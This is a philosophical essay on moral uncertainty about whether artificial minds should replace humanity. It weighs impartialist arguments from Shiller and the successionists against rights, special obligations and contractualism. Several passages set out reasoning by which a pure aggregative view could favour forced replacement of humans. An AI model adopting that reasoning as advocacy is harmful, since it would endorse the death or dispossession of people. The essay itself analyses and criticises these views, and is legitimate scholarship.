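# Replacing Humanity with AI under Moral Uncertainty: Weighing Impartial Value against Rights and Duties to Humans

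## The choice and the terms needed to discuss it

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory or principle is correct. A person can know every relevant fact about a choice and still be morally uncertain. Philosophers treat this as a problem about decisions because people usually have to act long before anyone settles the moral question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Jansenist theologians of the seventeenth century held that one should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while their Jesuit opponents would allow an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Philosophers returned to the subject late in the twentieth century and have studied it steadily since Ted Lockhart's *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* appeared in 2000.

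Moral theories divide sharply on replacement, in which artificial minds take over humanity's place and resources by force, by consent or in part. The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argued that humans should peacefully bring about their own extinction once they can design artificial creatures with much better lives. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that such ideas have gradually gained momentum in recent years. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes the journalist Sigal Samuel, who describes "AI successionists" as people who would hand the world to AI even if humans went extinct. Torres objects to the label because it hides a larger group, who also expect posthumans to displace our species but want those posthumans to be transformed versions of present people. In this report, replacement means the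 successionists' version, in which the successors are new minds rather than continuations of existing people.

Replacement also differs from giving machines control over decisions, since humans might let AI systems govern and still keep their numbers and wealth. The public dispute of November 2026 was about control. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems. The same day, Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will.

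### Being unsure of the facts and being unsure of morality

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) introduces its subject with an example. Alice has £20, which she can spend on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows exactly what the money would do in either case, so more research on bed nets would not help her. But she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she doesn't know whether the meal is permissible.

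A pair of cases about a doctor, Susan, shows how similar the two kinds of uncertainty are. In the factual version, adapted from the philosopher Frank Jackson, Susan's patient has one of two conditions, and she thinks them equally likely. One drug will cure him completely if he has the first condition and kill him if he has the second. Another drug does the reverse. A third drug will almost completely cure him whichever condition he has. Susan knows that one of the first two drugs is the best one for him, but she should still give the third, because each of the others has a 50% chance of killing him.

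In the moral version, Susan has one vial of medicine and two dying patients: Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. Giving Anne all of it produces 50 units of welfare for her and none for Charlotte. Giving Charlotte all of it produces 100 units for her and none for Anne. If Susan splits the vial, each patient gets 49. Susan knows all this and is certain that one should add up welfare, but she thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare has no moral value and that it has the same value as human welfare. If it has none, the three options are worth 50, 0 and 49. If it has the same value, they are worth 50, 100 and 98. Splitting the vial is slightly wrong on both views, while each alternative is extremely wrong on one of them. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that Susan would be morally reckless not to split it, just as she would be reckless to gamble with the drugs.

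Both kinds of uncertainty arise about artificial minds. Someone may doubt whether a given AI system can feel or want anything, but be quite sure that harming it would be wrong if it can. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes such a case, with doubt about whether an act harms a being with welfare but no fundamental doubt about what is permissible. Someone else may be convinced that the system has a rich and happy life, but wonder whether that life counts for as much as a human one, or whether any amount of such happiness could justify driving a human family off its land. The two kinds of uncertainty are not always easy to separate. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) imagine a mind whose preference is that someone press a particular red button at least once. Whether pressing the button makes that mind better off depends on what well-being is, which no measurement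 of the mind would settle.

### Credence, choiceworthiness and hedging

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.2 in a moral theory thinks it is four times as likely to be false as true. Credences need not be precise, but MacAskill and colleagues use precise ones for convenience. They leave open whether the credences that matter are the ones a person actually has or the ones that person should have given the evidence.

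They also argue that almost nobody should put all their credence in one moral view, because ethics is hard, equally careful people disagree about it, and people are overconfident. In psychological studies, subjects who said they were 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time. Applying this result to ethics is an inference, since the researchers could check the answers in those studies but nobody can check fundamental moral claims in the same way. The inference is still reasonable, and it applies as much to people who are sure that humanity must never give way to machines as to people who are sure that it should.

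An option's choiceworthiness, according to a theory, is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, all things considered. The term is more neutral than "value" or "goodness", which would suggest that every theory judges acts by their results. An act can be low in choiceworthiness because it breaks a promise or violates a right. On some theories, one option can be far more choiceworthy than another. Other theories only rank options, so there is no answer to how much more choiceworthy one is than another. MacAskill and colleagues generally count an option as permissible when no available option is more choiceworthy.

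Hedging means taking account of several moral theories one thinks may be true when making a choice. Susan hedges when she splits the vial, but hedging does not always involve a compromise. In another of the book's cases, Jane can order foie gras or a vegetarian risotto and would enjoy them equally. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral value, but she also finds the opposite view plausible. The risotto is better on one of these views and worse on neither, so it dominates the foie gras, and she has a reason to order it.

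Some philosophers deny that a person's beliefs about moral principles affect what they ought to do. Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden hold versions of this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls externalism. On this view, what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and the person's beliefs about the facts. Weatherson argues that an agent who hedges between moral views must care about doing the right thing whatever it turns out to be, which he considers a kind of fetishism. He thinks a good person cares about a sick patient, for example, and that it is strange to care about rightness as such. Harman argues that if moral beliefs changed what one ought to do, moral ignorance would be an excuse, and she thinks it isn't one.

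MacAskill and colleagues answer the charge of fetishism by arguing that a conscientious person cares both about the patient and about whether the treatment is wrong, and that someone who cared about only one of these would be lacking something. They also distinguish two senses of "ought". The first concerns which act is right, which the true moral theory determines. The second concerns what a person should do when they can't tell which theory is true. The case of Susan and the vial supports this distinction well. Splitting the vial is wrong on both of the views she considers, so the sense in which she ought to split it can't come from either view. An externalist can refuse to recognise the second sense, but can then only advise Susan to act on a truth she doesn't have.

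### Two families of moral theory

Aggregative impartialism is the view that one should bring about the greatest sum of value, counting equal welfare equally whatever kind of being has it. Its best-known form is total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by their total welfare. On such a view, gains to some can make up for losses to others. Whether those who gain are human and how they got what they have, including by force, matter only through their effects on the sum. Shulman and Bostrom discuss artificial minds that would turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do. They write that if such minds already existed, a simple utilitarianism would require humans to transfer everything to them and to perish once humans were of no further use. Shulman and Bostrom do not recommend this. *Eigenism* (2026), a work hostile to utilitarianism, interprets its implications in much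 the same way.

The theories in the other family are agent-relative, which means that the content of a duty refers to the person who has it, as in "do not kill" or "care for your own". Some of these duties are constraints, which prohibit a type of act even when doing it would have better results. Someone bound by a constraint against killing may not kill one person even to stop two other killings. According to absolutism, some constraints may never be broken, while on milder views a constraint may be broken when enough lives depend on it. Other agent-relative duties are special obligations, which people owe to particular beings because of their relation to them. Parents have them towards their children, and on some views humans have them towards fellow humans. Constraints and special obligations can lead to different views about the end of humanity. Someone who believes in rights may think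 that artificial minds would have the same rights as people and see nothing wrong in humanity's fading away by free choice, while someone who believes in special obligations may think it a betrayal to let humanity end, even if everyone freely agreed to it.

### Four futures

Suppose someone can choose which of four futures comes about. In *forced replacement*, artificial minds take everything, and humans are dead or dispossessed. In *voluntary replacement*, humans choose to have few or no children, and artificial minds inherit the world as the last generations die of old age. This is close to Shiller's proposal, which excludes both force and suicide. In a *shared future*, humans keep about 1% of all resources, and artificial minds have the rest. In a *human future*, humans keep everything.

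The example closely resembles one in Shulman and Bostrom, who compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to digital minds, and giving 99.99% to digital minds and the rest to humans. These three policies differ only in how much each side gets. Separating forced from voluntary replacement also accounts for how the transfer happens, which is the main concern of a theory of rights.

A few assumptions ensure that the case tests only moral uncertainty. The decision-maker knows what each option would lead to, and knows that the artificial minds would be conscious and have good lives. Those minds do not exist yet, so a human future takes nothing from anyone. In the shared future, humans give up their 99% by agreement. Otherwise, many defenders of rights would object to the shared future too, because deontological theories (theories built on duties and prohibitions) often forbid redistributing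 other people's possessions, as Shulman and Bostrom point out.

The table gives the verdicts of three theories. The scores in it are made-up figures for illustration, and nobody has estimated the real ones.

| Option | Aggregative impartialism (score) | Rights view | Special-obligations view (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced replacement | 100 | Impermissible | 4th |
| Voluntary replacement | 90 | Permissible | 3rd |
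| Shared future | 99 | Permissible | 2nd |
| Human future | 10 | Permissible | 1st |

The impartialist scores already include the suffering that force would cause. The shared future loses one point, which can be attributed to the resources that humans keep. Voluntary replacement loses ten, which can be attributed to the wait of several generations while humans go on using most of the world. The rights view only sorts the options into two groups. An actual defender of rights might add that giving one's wealth to happier beings is admirable, beyond what duty requires, but the example omits such refinements. The special-obligations view ranks all the options, from the future in which humanity keeps most to the one in which other minds destroy or rob it, but does not indicate how far apart they are.

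Jane's reasoning about the risotto already rules out voluntary replacement. The shared future scores higher than voluntary replacement on aggregative impartialism and ranks higher on the special-obligations view, and the rights view permits both. Someone whose credence is divided among these three theories therefore has no reason to prefer voluntary replacement to the shared future. This conclusion depends on the invented scores. If sharing the world with humans led to endless conflict, voluntary replacement might score higher than the shared future, and Jane's reasoning would no longer rule it out.

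Dominance does not settle anything else. Forced replacement scores one point higher than the shared future on aggregative impartialism, but it is forbidden on the rights view and comes last on the special-obligations view. The human future is better than the shared future on the special-obligations view, but 89 points worse on aggregative impartialism. Someone certain of aggregative impartialism would choose forced replacement, someone certain of the special-obligations view would choose the human future, and someone certain of the rights view could choose any option except forced replacement. What should someone who gives some credence to all three views do?

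## The impartial case for replacement

Under aggregative impartialism, the human future in the example scores far below the other options because artificial minds could produce much more welfare from the same resources. Shiller reaches a similar ranking without assuming that one should maximise total welfare. His Artificial Replacement Thesis is that humans should bring about their own extinction once they can create creatures that have much better lives and use resources more efficiently than humans do. His moral premise is a principle about future generations that many opponents of utilitarianism might accept.

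### Shiller's premises

Shiller assumes that people will be able to build minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they choose, including consciousness, happiness, creativity and the capacity for relationships. He admits that consciousness is the controversial item on this list and only sketches a reason to expect it. Neurons seem to control human behaviour, and engineers are getting better at reproducing what neurons do, so the right arrangement of artificial neurons should behave as a person does. Whether it would also feel anything is open to debate, but he thinks the similarity would make its consciousness hard to deny.

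Shiller also assumes that designers could fairly easily spare these creatures human defects. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. As a result, humans age, want things they cannot have and treat one another cruelly. A designer starting afresh need not copy any of this. The assumption looks less safe for machines that learn from human writing. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) note that AI systems absorb the biases in their training data and repeat them with apparent authority. Still, both assumptions hold in the four-futures example.

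The moral premise, called the Future Beneficence Principle, is that people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who those future beings are. Land, energy, effort and raw materials are finite, and Shiller argues that they would support better lives if they went to artificial creatures. The principle therefore supports a peaceful transition if it requires little sacrifice from present people.

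Shiller compares this with the philosopher Julian Savulescu's view that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. If the best available child is artificial, that view seems to favour artificial children. Shiller prefers his own principle because it also covers every later generation, and a permanent utopia would keep producing benefits. He finds the stronger thesis that people should eradicate all animal life on Earth for the same purpose about as plausible.

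### From avoiding harm to providing benefits

Shiller derives the Future Beneficence Principle from a ban on harming future generations, the Future Nonmaleficence Principle. Under this ban, people should not improve their own well-being if doing so causes a far greater loss of well-being in future generations, even if it also changes who will exist. Climate change shows why the last clause is needed. A policy of burning fossil fuels affects who meets whom and which children they have, so many of the people who later suffer from warming would never have existed under a different policy. If their lives are worth living, the policy has not made them worse off. Philosophers call this the nonidentity problem. Many people still think the policy is wrong, and the Future Nonmaleficence Principle expresses that judgement.

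Shiller argues that anyone who accepts the ban on harm will struggle to reject the call to benefit. One might object that harming is doing something, while failing to benefit is merely allowing something. Shiller doubts this distinction and thinks its appeal comes from the difference between intending a result and foreseeing it. Neither of his principles mentions intentions, so that difference cannot justify accepting one and rejecting the other. People who believe in moral constraints often rely on the distinction between doing and allowing, and they will think he dismisses it too quickly.

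The distinction between lowering people's well-being, which might be wrong, and not raising it, which might be permissible, breaks down when a choice determines who will exist. Each option produces a different population with its own level of well-being, so no fixed group of people becomes better or worse off. A rule against choosing the lower level is then also a rule in favour of choosing the higher one. Shiller doubts that history was already on a course that could serve as a baseline, because the future depends so heavily on the choice itself.

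His other argument is that most large policies have some bad effects in the far future as well as good ones. If reasons to benefit could never balance reasons not to harm, people could adopt almost none of these policies. This shows that benefits have some weight, but not that they have as much weight as harms. Someone could give a harm three times the weight of an equal benefit and still approve of many such policies. Giving harms this extra weight would not weaken Shiller's case much, because his principle concerns only very large benefits that require little sacrifice.

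### How far impartialism supports Shiller's limits

Shiller rules out force and suicide, so replacement would have to happen through births. Artificial children could replace human ones within a generation, or each human generation could be significantly smaller than the last. Because his principle applies only when people would sacrifice little, the transition would have to leave them in relative comfort. He suggests that the last humans need not be lonely, since they would have one another and their artificial children.

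He does not want to bar anyone from having natural children, and he allows that a right to reproductive autonomy may permit people to choose what kind of children to have. He also leaves open whether humanity is obliged to replace itself. It might do nothing wrong by declining, even if replacing itself would be "the good and decent thing" to do. He accepts that a token number of humans could survive in small communities for the sake of diversity.

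A purely aggregative view has no such limits built in. Suppose that the world's resources would produce 50 units of welfare a year under AI control and 5 under human control, and that peaceful replacement would take 200 years longer than replacement by force. The delay could then reduce total welfare by up to 45 × 200 = 9,000 units. If force would reduce it by less than the delay would, the aggregative view favours force.

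An impartialist can still have good reasons to oppose force. People would fight back, the war might ruin the resources, and whoever started it might be wrong about whether the machines could feel anything. But these reasons are instrumental, meaning they depend on the consequences of force. In the four-futures example, the decision-maker knows the results and the scores already include the suffering, so these reasons no longer count against force. An impartialist would likewise protect reproductive autonomy only while overriding it would reduce welfare overall, and would keep a token human population only if it contributed more to diversity or welfare than artificial minds could with the same resources.

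The same reasoning complicates the usual case for delaying advanced AI, which treats slower medical progress as negligible compared with the risk that AI might wipe out all future human generations. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* disputes that utilitarianism supplies the premises for this case. A utilitarian has to weigh the loss of those generations against whatever welfare the AI systems would have.

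With a token human population added, Shiller's version of voluntary replacement comes close to the shared future.

### Objections to the thesis

Shiller partly agrees with the view that imperfection makes human lives better because achievements mean more when failure is possible. But he replies that humans are very unlikely to have ended up with exactly the right amount of misery, and that nobody teaches children to manage money badly so that their later solvency will mean more. Designers could also give artificial creatures whatever obstacles would improve their lives, and could make them mortal if it is good for them to die eventually.

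Another objection is that humans could improve themselves instead. The larger group that Torres describes hopes for roughly this, since they want posthumans to be transformed versions of present people. Shiller thinks that starting from scratch will probably be easier than repairing bodies and minds that nobody designed for repair. He adds that even perfected humans would need food, space and property, and that feeding people has already turned much of the Earth's surface into farmland. The argument about resources is the stronger of the two, since medicine might advance faster than he expects, but it applies less clearly to people who hope to upload their minds to computers and would no longer need farmland.

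Shiller also responds to the objection that replacing humanity would make the world less diverse. He argues that artificial creatures could vary much more than humans, who differ from one another only within fairly narrow limits. A well-off artificial population might also leave more of the Earth in its natural state than humanity does. He adds that it may be unfair to create beings with worse lives just to make the world more varied. And if the existence of a species is valuable in itself, a small population would preserve that value.

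Shiller acknowledges that some readers will treat his conclusion as a reason to reject an assumption, and he names three they could reject, including that artificial minds can be created and that anyone could know this had happened. He finds doubt about our knowledge very reasonable, but warns that it doesn't address the moral question and that a better understanding of the mind might remove it. *Should The Future Be Human?* raises a related worry that consciousness might accompany only a few kinds of information processing, so AI could outcompete humans and leave a universe without experience.

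Sceptics could also say that human value is irreplaceable. Shiller sees nothing but naturalness that could make it so, and he thinks it arbitrary to treat naturalness as a chief virtue. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value, and they would create artificial successors only to save some of that value if extinction threatened. They argue partly that if Earth is the only place with anything of intrinsic value, its most valuable inhabitants have cosmic importance. But this argument would no longer single out humans once artificial minds had such value too, and their plan for successors assumes that at least some human value can be transferred.

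The remaining way to reject Shiller's conclusion is to hold that people owe little to future generations. Shiller calls this an extreme view with few adherents. Accepting it would also mean giving up a common objection to climate damage.

### Whether accepted principles demote human interests

Shiller's principle is about which beings to create. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong examine principles about how to treat beings that exist or may soon exist, and find that these could also give human interests low priority. Under one principle, the concern owed to a being is proportional to its capacity for pleasure, pain and similar experiences. There are about 10 billion billion insects, so if each has a millionth of the average human's capacity, together they would count as much as 10 trillion humans, more than a thousand times the present population. Another principle gives any being that can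 consciously deliberate as well as a human at least the same rights as humans. This could also have radical results if AI systems soon have that ability, become numerous and want things that conflict with human interests.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong develop the point in a review of three recent books. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Jonathan Birch asks people to take proportionate precautions against causing suffering to any being with a realistic chance of being sentient, and he lets citizen panels decide what is proportionate. The reviewers expect human panels to protect human interests, so they imagine a bolder philosopher, "Birch+", who keeps Birch's principles but rejects the panels. If insects had a 10% chance of being a millionth as sentient as humans, a panel with seats allotted by expected total sentience would have about a hundred insect delegates for every human one.

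In *The Moral Circle*, Jeff Sebo takes seriously the views that all beings who matter have an equal stake in life and that their interests add up. In an earlier article, he endorsed in principle what he calls the "rebugnant conclusion", that, other things being equal, one should choose ants over humans if the ants would have more pleasure in total. But he finds practical reasons to keep humans for now. For example, they might colonise the galaxy and create many more happy beings than would exist if humans disappeared early. Impartialism gives Shiller's limits the same kind of instrumental support. Sebo thinks people might eventually have a duty to devote most of their resources to nonhumans.

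The third book, Webb Keane's *Animals, Robots, Gods*, is a work of anthropology that describes how people may extend religious practices to AI. The reviewers observe that worshipping AI could lead people to put its interests before human ones, and they warn that people might end up worshipping their own prejudices.

Theories that don't add up welfare may also be vulnerable to the case for replacement. The reviewers ask why, if reason and emotional depth place humans above other animals, beings with more of both should not rank above humans. They suggest that people might then have a duty to create such beings and make way for them. That duty needs a further premise, because a being's high moral status can explain how others must treat it once it exists without implying that anyone must create it. In the four-futures example, the artificial minds do not exist yet, so equal rights for AI would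 not by themselves favour replacement.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong take no side on whether to accept the radical conclusion or to treat it as so absurd that the principles must be wrong. Someone who is morally uncertain can give the conclusion partial credence. If a set of premises entails a conclusion, one's credence in the conclusion should be at least as high as one's credence that all the premises are true. For example, someone with a credence of 0.8 in each of three independent premises should have a credence of at least about 0.51 in the conclusion. Someone who keeps their credence in the conclusion at or below 0.05 should also lower their credence that all the premises are true to 0.05 or less. Giving the conclusion zero credence requires certainty that at least one premise is false.

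### Advocates and critics of AI succession

In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, gathered sympathisers in New York to discuss a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe and that humans may not be its best carriers. If AI could spread consciousness further and create kinds of bliss that humans cannot imagine, he asked, shouldn't people let it? His argument resembles Shiller's because it rests on the value that the successors' lives would contain.

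Another advocate, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationism movement in 2022, instead speaks of having faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. Even if this drive exists, it doesn't follow that its results are good.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that succession to AI or to AI-enhanced humans is inevitable. He argued that no organisation can impose a single view on humanity, that researchers will work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. Patel accepted these steps but replied that they could lead to very different futures, including terrible ones. Sutton encouraged people to be proud of a transition from beings that merely reproduce to beings that someone designs and understands, and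 said people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring. Patel answered that kinship is not enough, since Nazis were human and nobody would happily give them power. Sutton also wants any change to be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with his prediction that the most intelligent will gain power whatever anyone wants.

It is hard to tell how common such views are. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes the technologist Jaron Lanier as saying that few people think humans should get out of the way for AI, but that those few have great influence. Vox reports that employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended Faggella's symposium, though attendance doesn't establish agreement. Public statements can also be ambiguous. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader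 is a small program that starts a larger one). *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took this as support for replacing humanity, but Musk did not say in the post that humans should disappear.

In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio objects that people with Sutton's outlook are playing dice with humanity's future. Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, argues that value is always value to someone and that humans are valuable to themselves, which is a fair challenge to talk of a cosmic point of view. But conscious machines would also be "someone", so Samuel's argument excludes them only if beings who do not exist yet have no claim on present people. Shiller's argument about climate change would apply to that reply too, because future humans do not exist yet either.

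*The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that these ideas spread because thinking about AI's risks is uncomfortable, and people can relieve the discomfort by coming to see replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. Shiller suggests that resistance to his thesis comes from the same kind of attachment that biases people towards their own sex or race. Neither explanation, even if correct, would show that the belief it explains is false.

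*Why I am not a successionist* grants that utilitarianism implies accepting replacement by an AI that truly maximises value, and that a definition of value requiring biological humans would be hard to justify. It objects to replacement because of a preference for one's own kind, like people's preference for their relatives over strangers with similar traits. Shiller would class that preference with racial bias, but few people consider it a bias to love their own children more than a stranger's.

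## What rights and special obligations to humans forbid

An aggregative impartialist weighs the harm that forced replacement does to humans alongside its other good and bad effects. People who believe in constraints think those humans' rights limit how anyone may pursue the benefits of replacement. People who believe in special obligations to humans may object even when replacement violates no one's rights.

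### Side constraints and inviolability

The best-known modern defence of rights as constraints is Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). It opens with the claim that individuals have rights, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* calls "famously bold". The Fraser Institute's *Theory of Rights* (2022) points out that Nozick argues for this claim in his third chapter, where he describes rights as "moral side constraints upon what we may do", although some critics think he simply assumes it.

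A side constraint differs from a goal. In a standard test case for constraints, a mob will kill five innocent people unless the police hang an innocent man. An official whose goal was to minimize killings would hang him. An official who treated the right to life as a side constraint would refuse, because the constraint applies to what the official does, however many killings other people commit. The philosopher Frances Kamm (2024) adds that a side constraint has priority over the greater good rather than just weighing against it, so people may produce the greater good only in ways that respect the constraint.

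Nozick's main argument is that people lead separate lives. Someone may sensibly accept an hour of pain at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache, since the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. But when one person suffers so that others can gain, the victim only loses, and no larger being called society bears the loss and enjoys the gain. In the same way, a family driven off its land gets nothing from the happiness of the minds that take it over.

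Nozick also invented the utility monster, a creature that gets enormous pleasure from other people's sacrifices. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, describe one that gets a hundred units of pleasure from each cookie, while a human gets one unit. A simple utilitarianism implies that people should give the monster all their cookies, a conclusion Nozick found implausible. The artificial minds in the four-futures example are much like utility monsters.

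According to *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), the separateness of persons may show that gains to others don't fully make up for a victim's loss, but Nozick is wrong to infer that they count for nothing. This objection is a bigger problem for absolutism than for milder views, and Nozick left open whether people may break a constraint to avert a moral catastrophe. Someone who holds a milder view would still have to decide whether missing out on a vast amount of artificial happiness is a catastrophe. It seems unlike the usual examples, since there would be no victims.

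Kamm defends constraints by appealing to the status of persons. A review of her book *Intricate Ethics* explains the argument with three people, Joe, Jim and Susan. Suppose morality permitted someone to violate Joe's rights to prevent similar violations of Jim's and Susan's. There might then be fewer violations, but all three would have a lower status, including the two who benefit, because anyone could permissibly use any of them in the same way. On this account, a person's status depends on what others may do to them, so a murder victim can still be inviolable because the murder was impermissible.

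One reply is that status has more than one component. A morality that allowed the sacrifice of Joe would also give each person a stronger claim to be saved, which might raise their status as much as the loss of inviolability lowers it. Another is that anyone who doubts constraints will also doubt that inviolability matters so much. Both replies have some force, and the argument is better at explaining what believers in constraints care about than at persuading their opponents. But it does show that permitting forced replacement would leave the successors no more secure in their rights than humans were. If people may kill humans to make room for happier minds, they may later kill those minds to make room for still happier ones.

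It is hard to say exactly what a constraint on killing forbids. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Voorhoeve notes in introducing an interview with Kamm that most people think turning the trolley is permissible. But they think pushing someone off a bridge to stop it is wrong, although this also kills one person and saves five. Roughly, Kamm thinks a harm can be permissible when it is an effect of the greater good itself, but not when it is a means of producing that good. Forced replacement resembles the bridge case because the artificial minds would get their resources by removing the people who hold them.

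If waste heat from billions of happy computers slowly made the Earth uninhabitable, human deaths would be a side effect, which makes this case harder to classify. It still differs from the trolley case, where five people will die if nobody acts, because nobody would die if nobody built the computers. Woollard's *Intricate Ethics and Inviolability* describes Kamm as drawing her fine distinctions from intuitive responses to cases. Most of these cases involve a handful of people, so the responses may not be reliable guides to a choice between whole populations.

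### What a constraint leaves open

A constraint against killing and robbery rules out forced replacement, but voluntary replacement involves neither. Nobody owes it to anyone else to have children, so if humanity dwindles because people choose small families, this violates no one's rights. Shiller's proposal excludes force, so it avoids the main objection a defender of rights would have.

Humans could also lose their property without any violation of rights. On Nozick's historical entitlement theory, a distribution of property is just if it came about through just steps, such as voluntary sales and gifts. Suppose that artificial minds earned more than humans and bought the world's land one farm at a time, at prices the sellers gladly accepted. Humans might end up with almost nothing although nobody had robbed them. People who believe in a right to a decent minimum would object at some point,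 but Nozick's theory offers much less basis for an objection.

However, each person has to consent, because a right protects its holder against majorities as well as individuals. If 99% of people voted for humanity to fade away, the rest would still have the right to keep their homes and raise children. Their descendants would live beside the artificial minds, much as in the shared future. Voluntary replacement can therefore be completed only if everyone makes the same choice, or if someone puts pressure on those who refuse. Forced sterilisation would clearly break a constraint. It is less clear whether it would be wrong to offer people artificial companions so charming that they lost interest in having families, since people would disagree about whether this was manipulation or simply a good product.

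Constraints are also agent-relative. Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, writes that a parent may not neglect their own children so that more children elsewhere receive loving care, and that nobody may break a promise just to reduce how many promises others break. In his view, people must attend first to their own wrongdoing. A constraint against forced replacement likewise forbids each person to carry it out, but it need not require anyone to stop others.

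Suppose an engineer learns that a rival laboratory is about to release machines that will kill everyone. The only way to stop this is to blow up a building with five innocent cleaners inside. An absolute constraint against killing the innocent forbids the explosion, even though the cleaners will die anyway if the machines get out. A less strict view would permit it because so much is at stake.

Most defenders of rights also think that people may defend themselves and have some duty to help others. Lazar's account of deontology includes duties to aid, though he considers them less demanding than duties not to harm. Such a duty could require the engineer to warn the authorities. But someone who believed only in the constraint could refuse to take part in forced replacement and do nothing more to prevent it.

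### A contractualist test

We can check these conclusions against contractualism, a non-utilitarian theory which holds, roughly, that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, each objection must concern what a principle would mean for some individual, so small complaints from many people don't add up to a large one.

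Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applies contractualism to extinction in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017). She considers four possible reasons why extinction would be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause various psychological traumas. She argues that a contractualist can admit only the last two. This fits the theory, since people who never exist can't object to a principle and the end of civilisation isn't in itself a burden on any individual.

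Her account supports the claim that what matters is how humanity ends. The victims of forced replacement could object to their own suffering and deaths. In voluntary replacement nobody dies early, so the only remaining objection is psychological, though it could still be serious. The last generations might grieve over the end of human history, and they would have had no say when their ancestors began to have fewer children. If Shiller is wrong about their comfort and they live in despair, a contractualist might condemn even voluntary replacement, which a simple ban on killing and robbery would not forbid.

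A contractualist who accepted the other two reasons would still find them weak objections to replacement, because artificial minds would continue rational life and civilisation. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019) challenges Finneron-Burns's treatment of merely possible people. But if possible humans have a claim to be born, possible artificial minds presumably have a similar claim to be created. Recognising such claims would make extinction without successors look worse and replacement look better by comparison.

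### Williams on loyalty to the species

An objection to voluntary replacement therefore needs some other basis, such as a special obligation to humans. The philosopher Bernard Williams gives the most influential defence of moral attachment to human beings as such in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He argues that humans are more important *to us*, which is unsurprising because we are human. He does not claim that humans are important from the point of view of the universe, because he thinks the universe has no point of view.

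Critics of speciesism (giving more weight to some beings' interests because of their species) reply that racists could say the same about their own race. Williams answers that racists who were challenged to justify themselves usually invented further reasons, such as the supposed intellectual weakness of the people they oppressed, while "It's a human being" seems to need no further reason. People who hear that humans are trapped in a burning building try to rescue them without asking how rational the victims are. Williams admits that, despite this difference, favoring humans could still be a prejudice.

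Williams also argues that its critics are in no better position. The philosopher Peter Singer thinks that self-awareness, rationality and similar capacities make killing a being especially serious, whatever its species. Williams asks why these capacities should matter morally if being human doesn't. If they matter because people value them, then being human matters too, because people also value that. If they matter because the world is simply better for containing them, that brings back the idea of cosmic importance.

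Many utilitarians appeal to an ideal observer who takes everyone's suffering equally into account. Williams replies that taking on all the suffering in the world would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who shared it would want to annihilate the planet. Singer and the philosopher Julian Savulescu answer that an observer who also took happiness into account would not necessarily want to do so. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams by arguing that an observer anything like a human being would be too tormented for the happiness to be much consolation. Singer and Savulescu have the stronger argument, because people can compare amounts of suffering and happiness without feeling all of it, even if no sane person could be the observer.

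Williams ends with a story about benevolent aliens with long experience of running peaceful societies. They offer to painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Williams expects humans to divide into collaborators and resisters, with the utilitarians among the collaborators. He then supposes that the aliens, who are fair-minded and well informed, conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. He doesn't see how people committed to wholly impartial principles could be sure that their reluctance to agree was more than self-serving prejudice. He says "Which side are you on?" is then the only question left.

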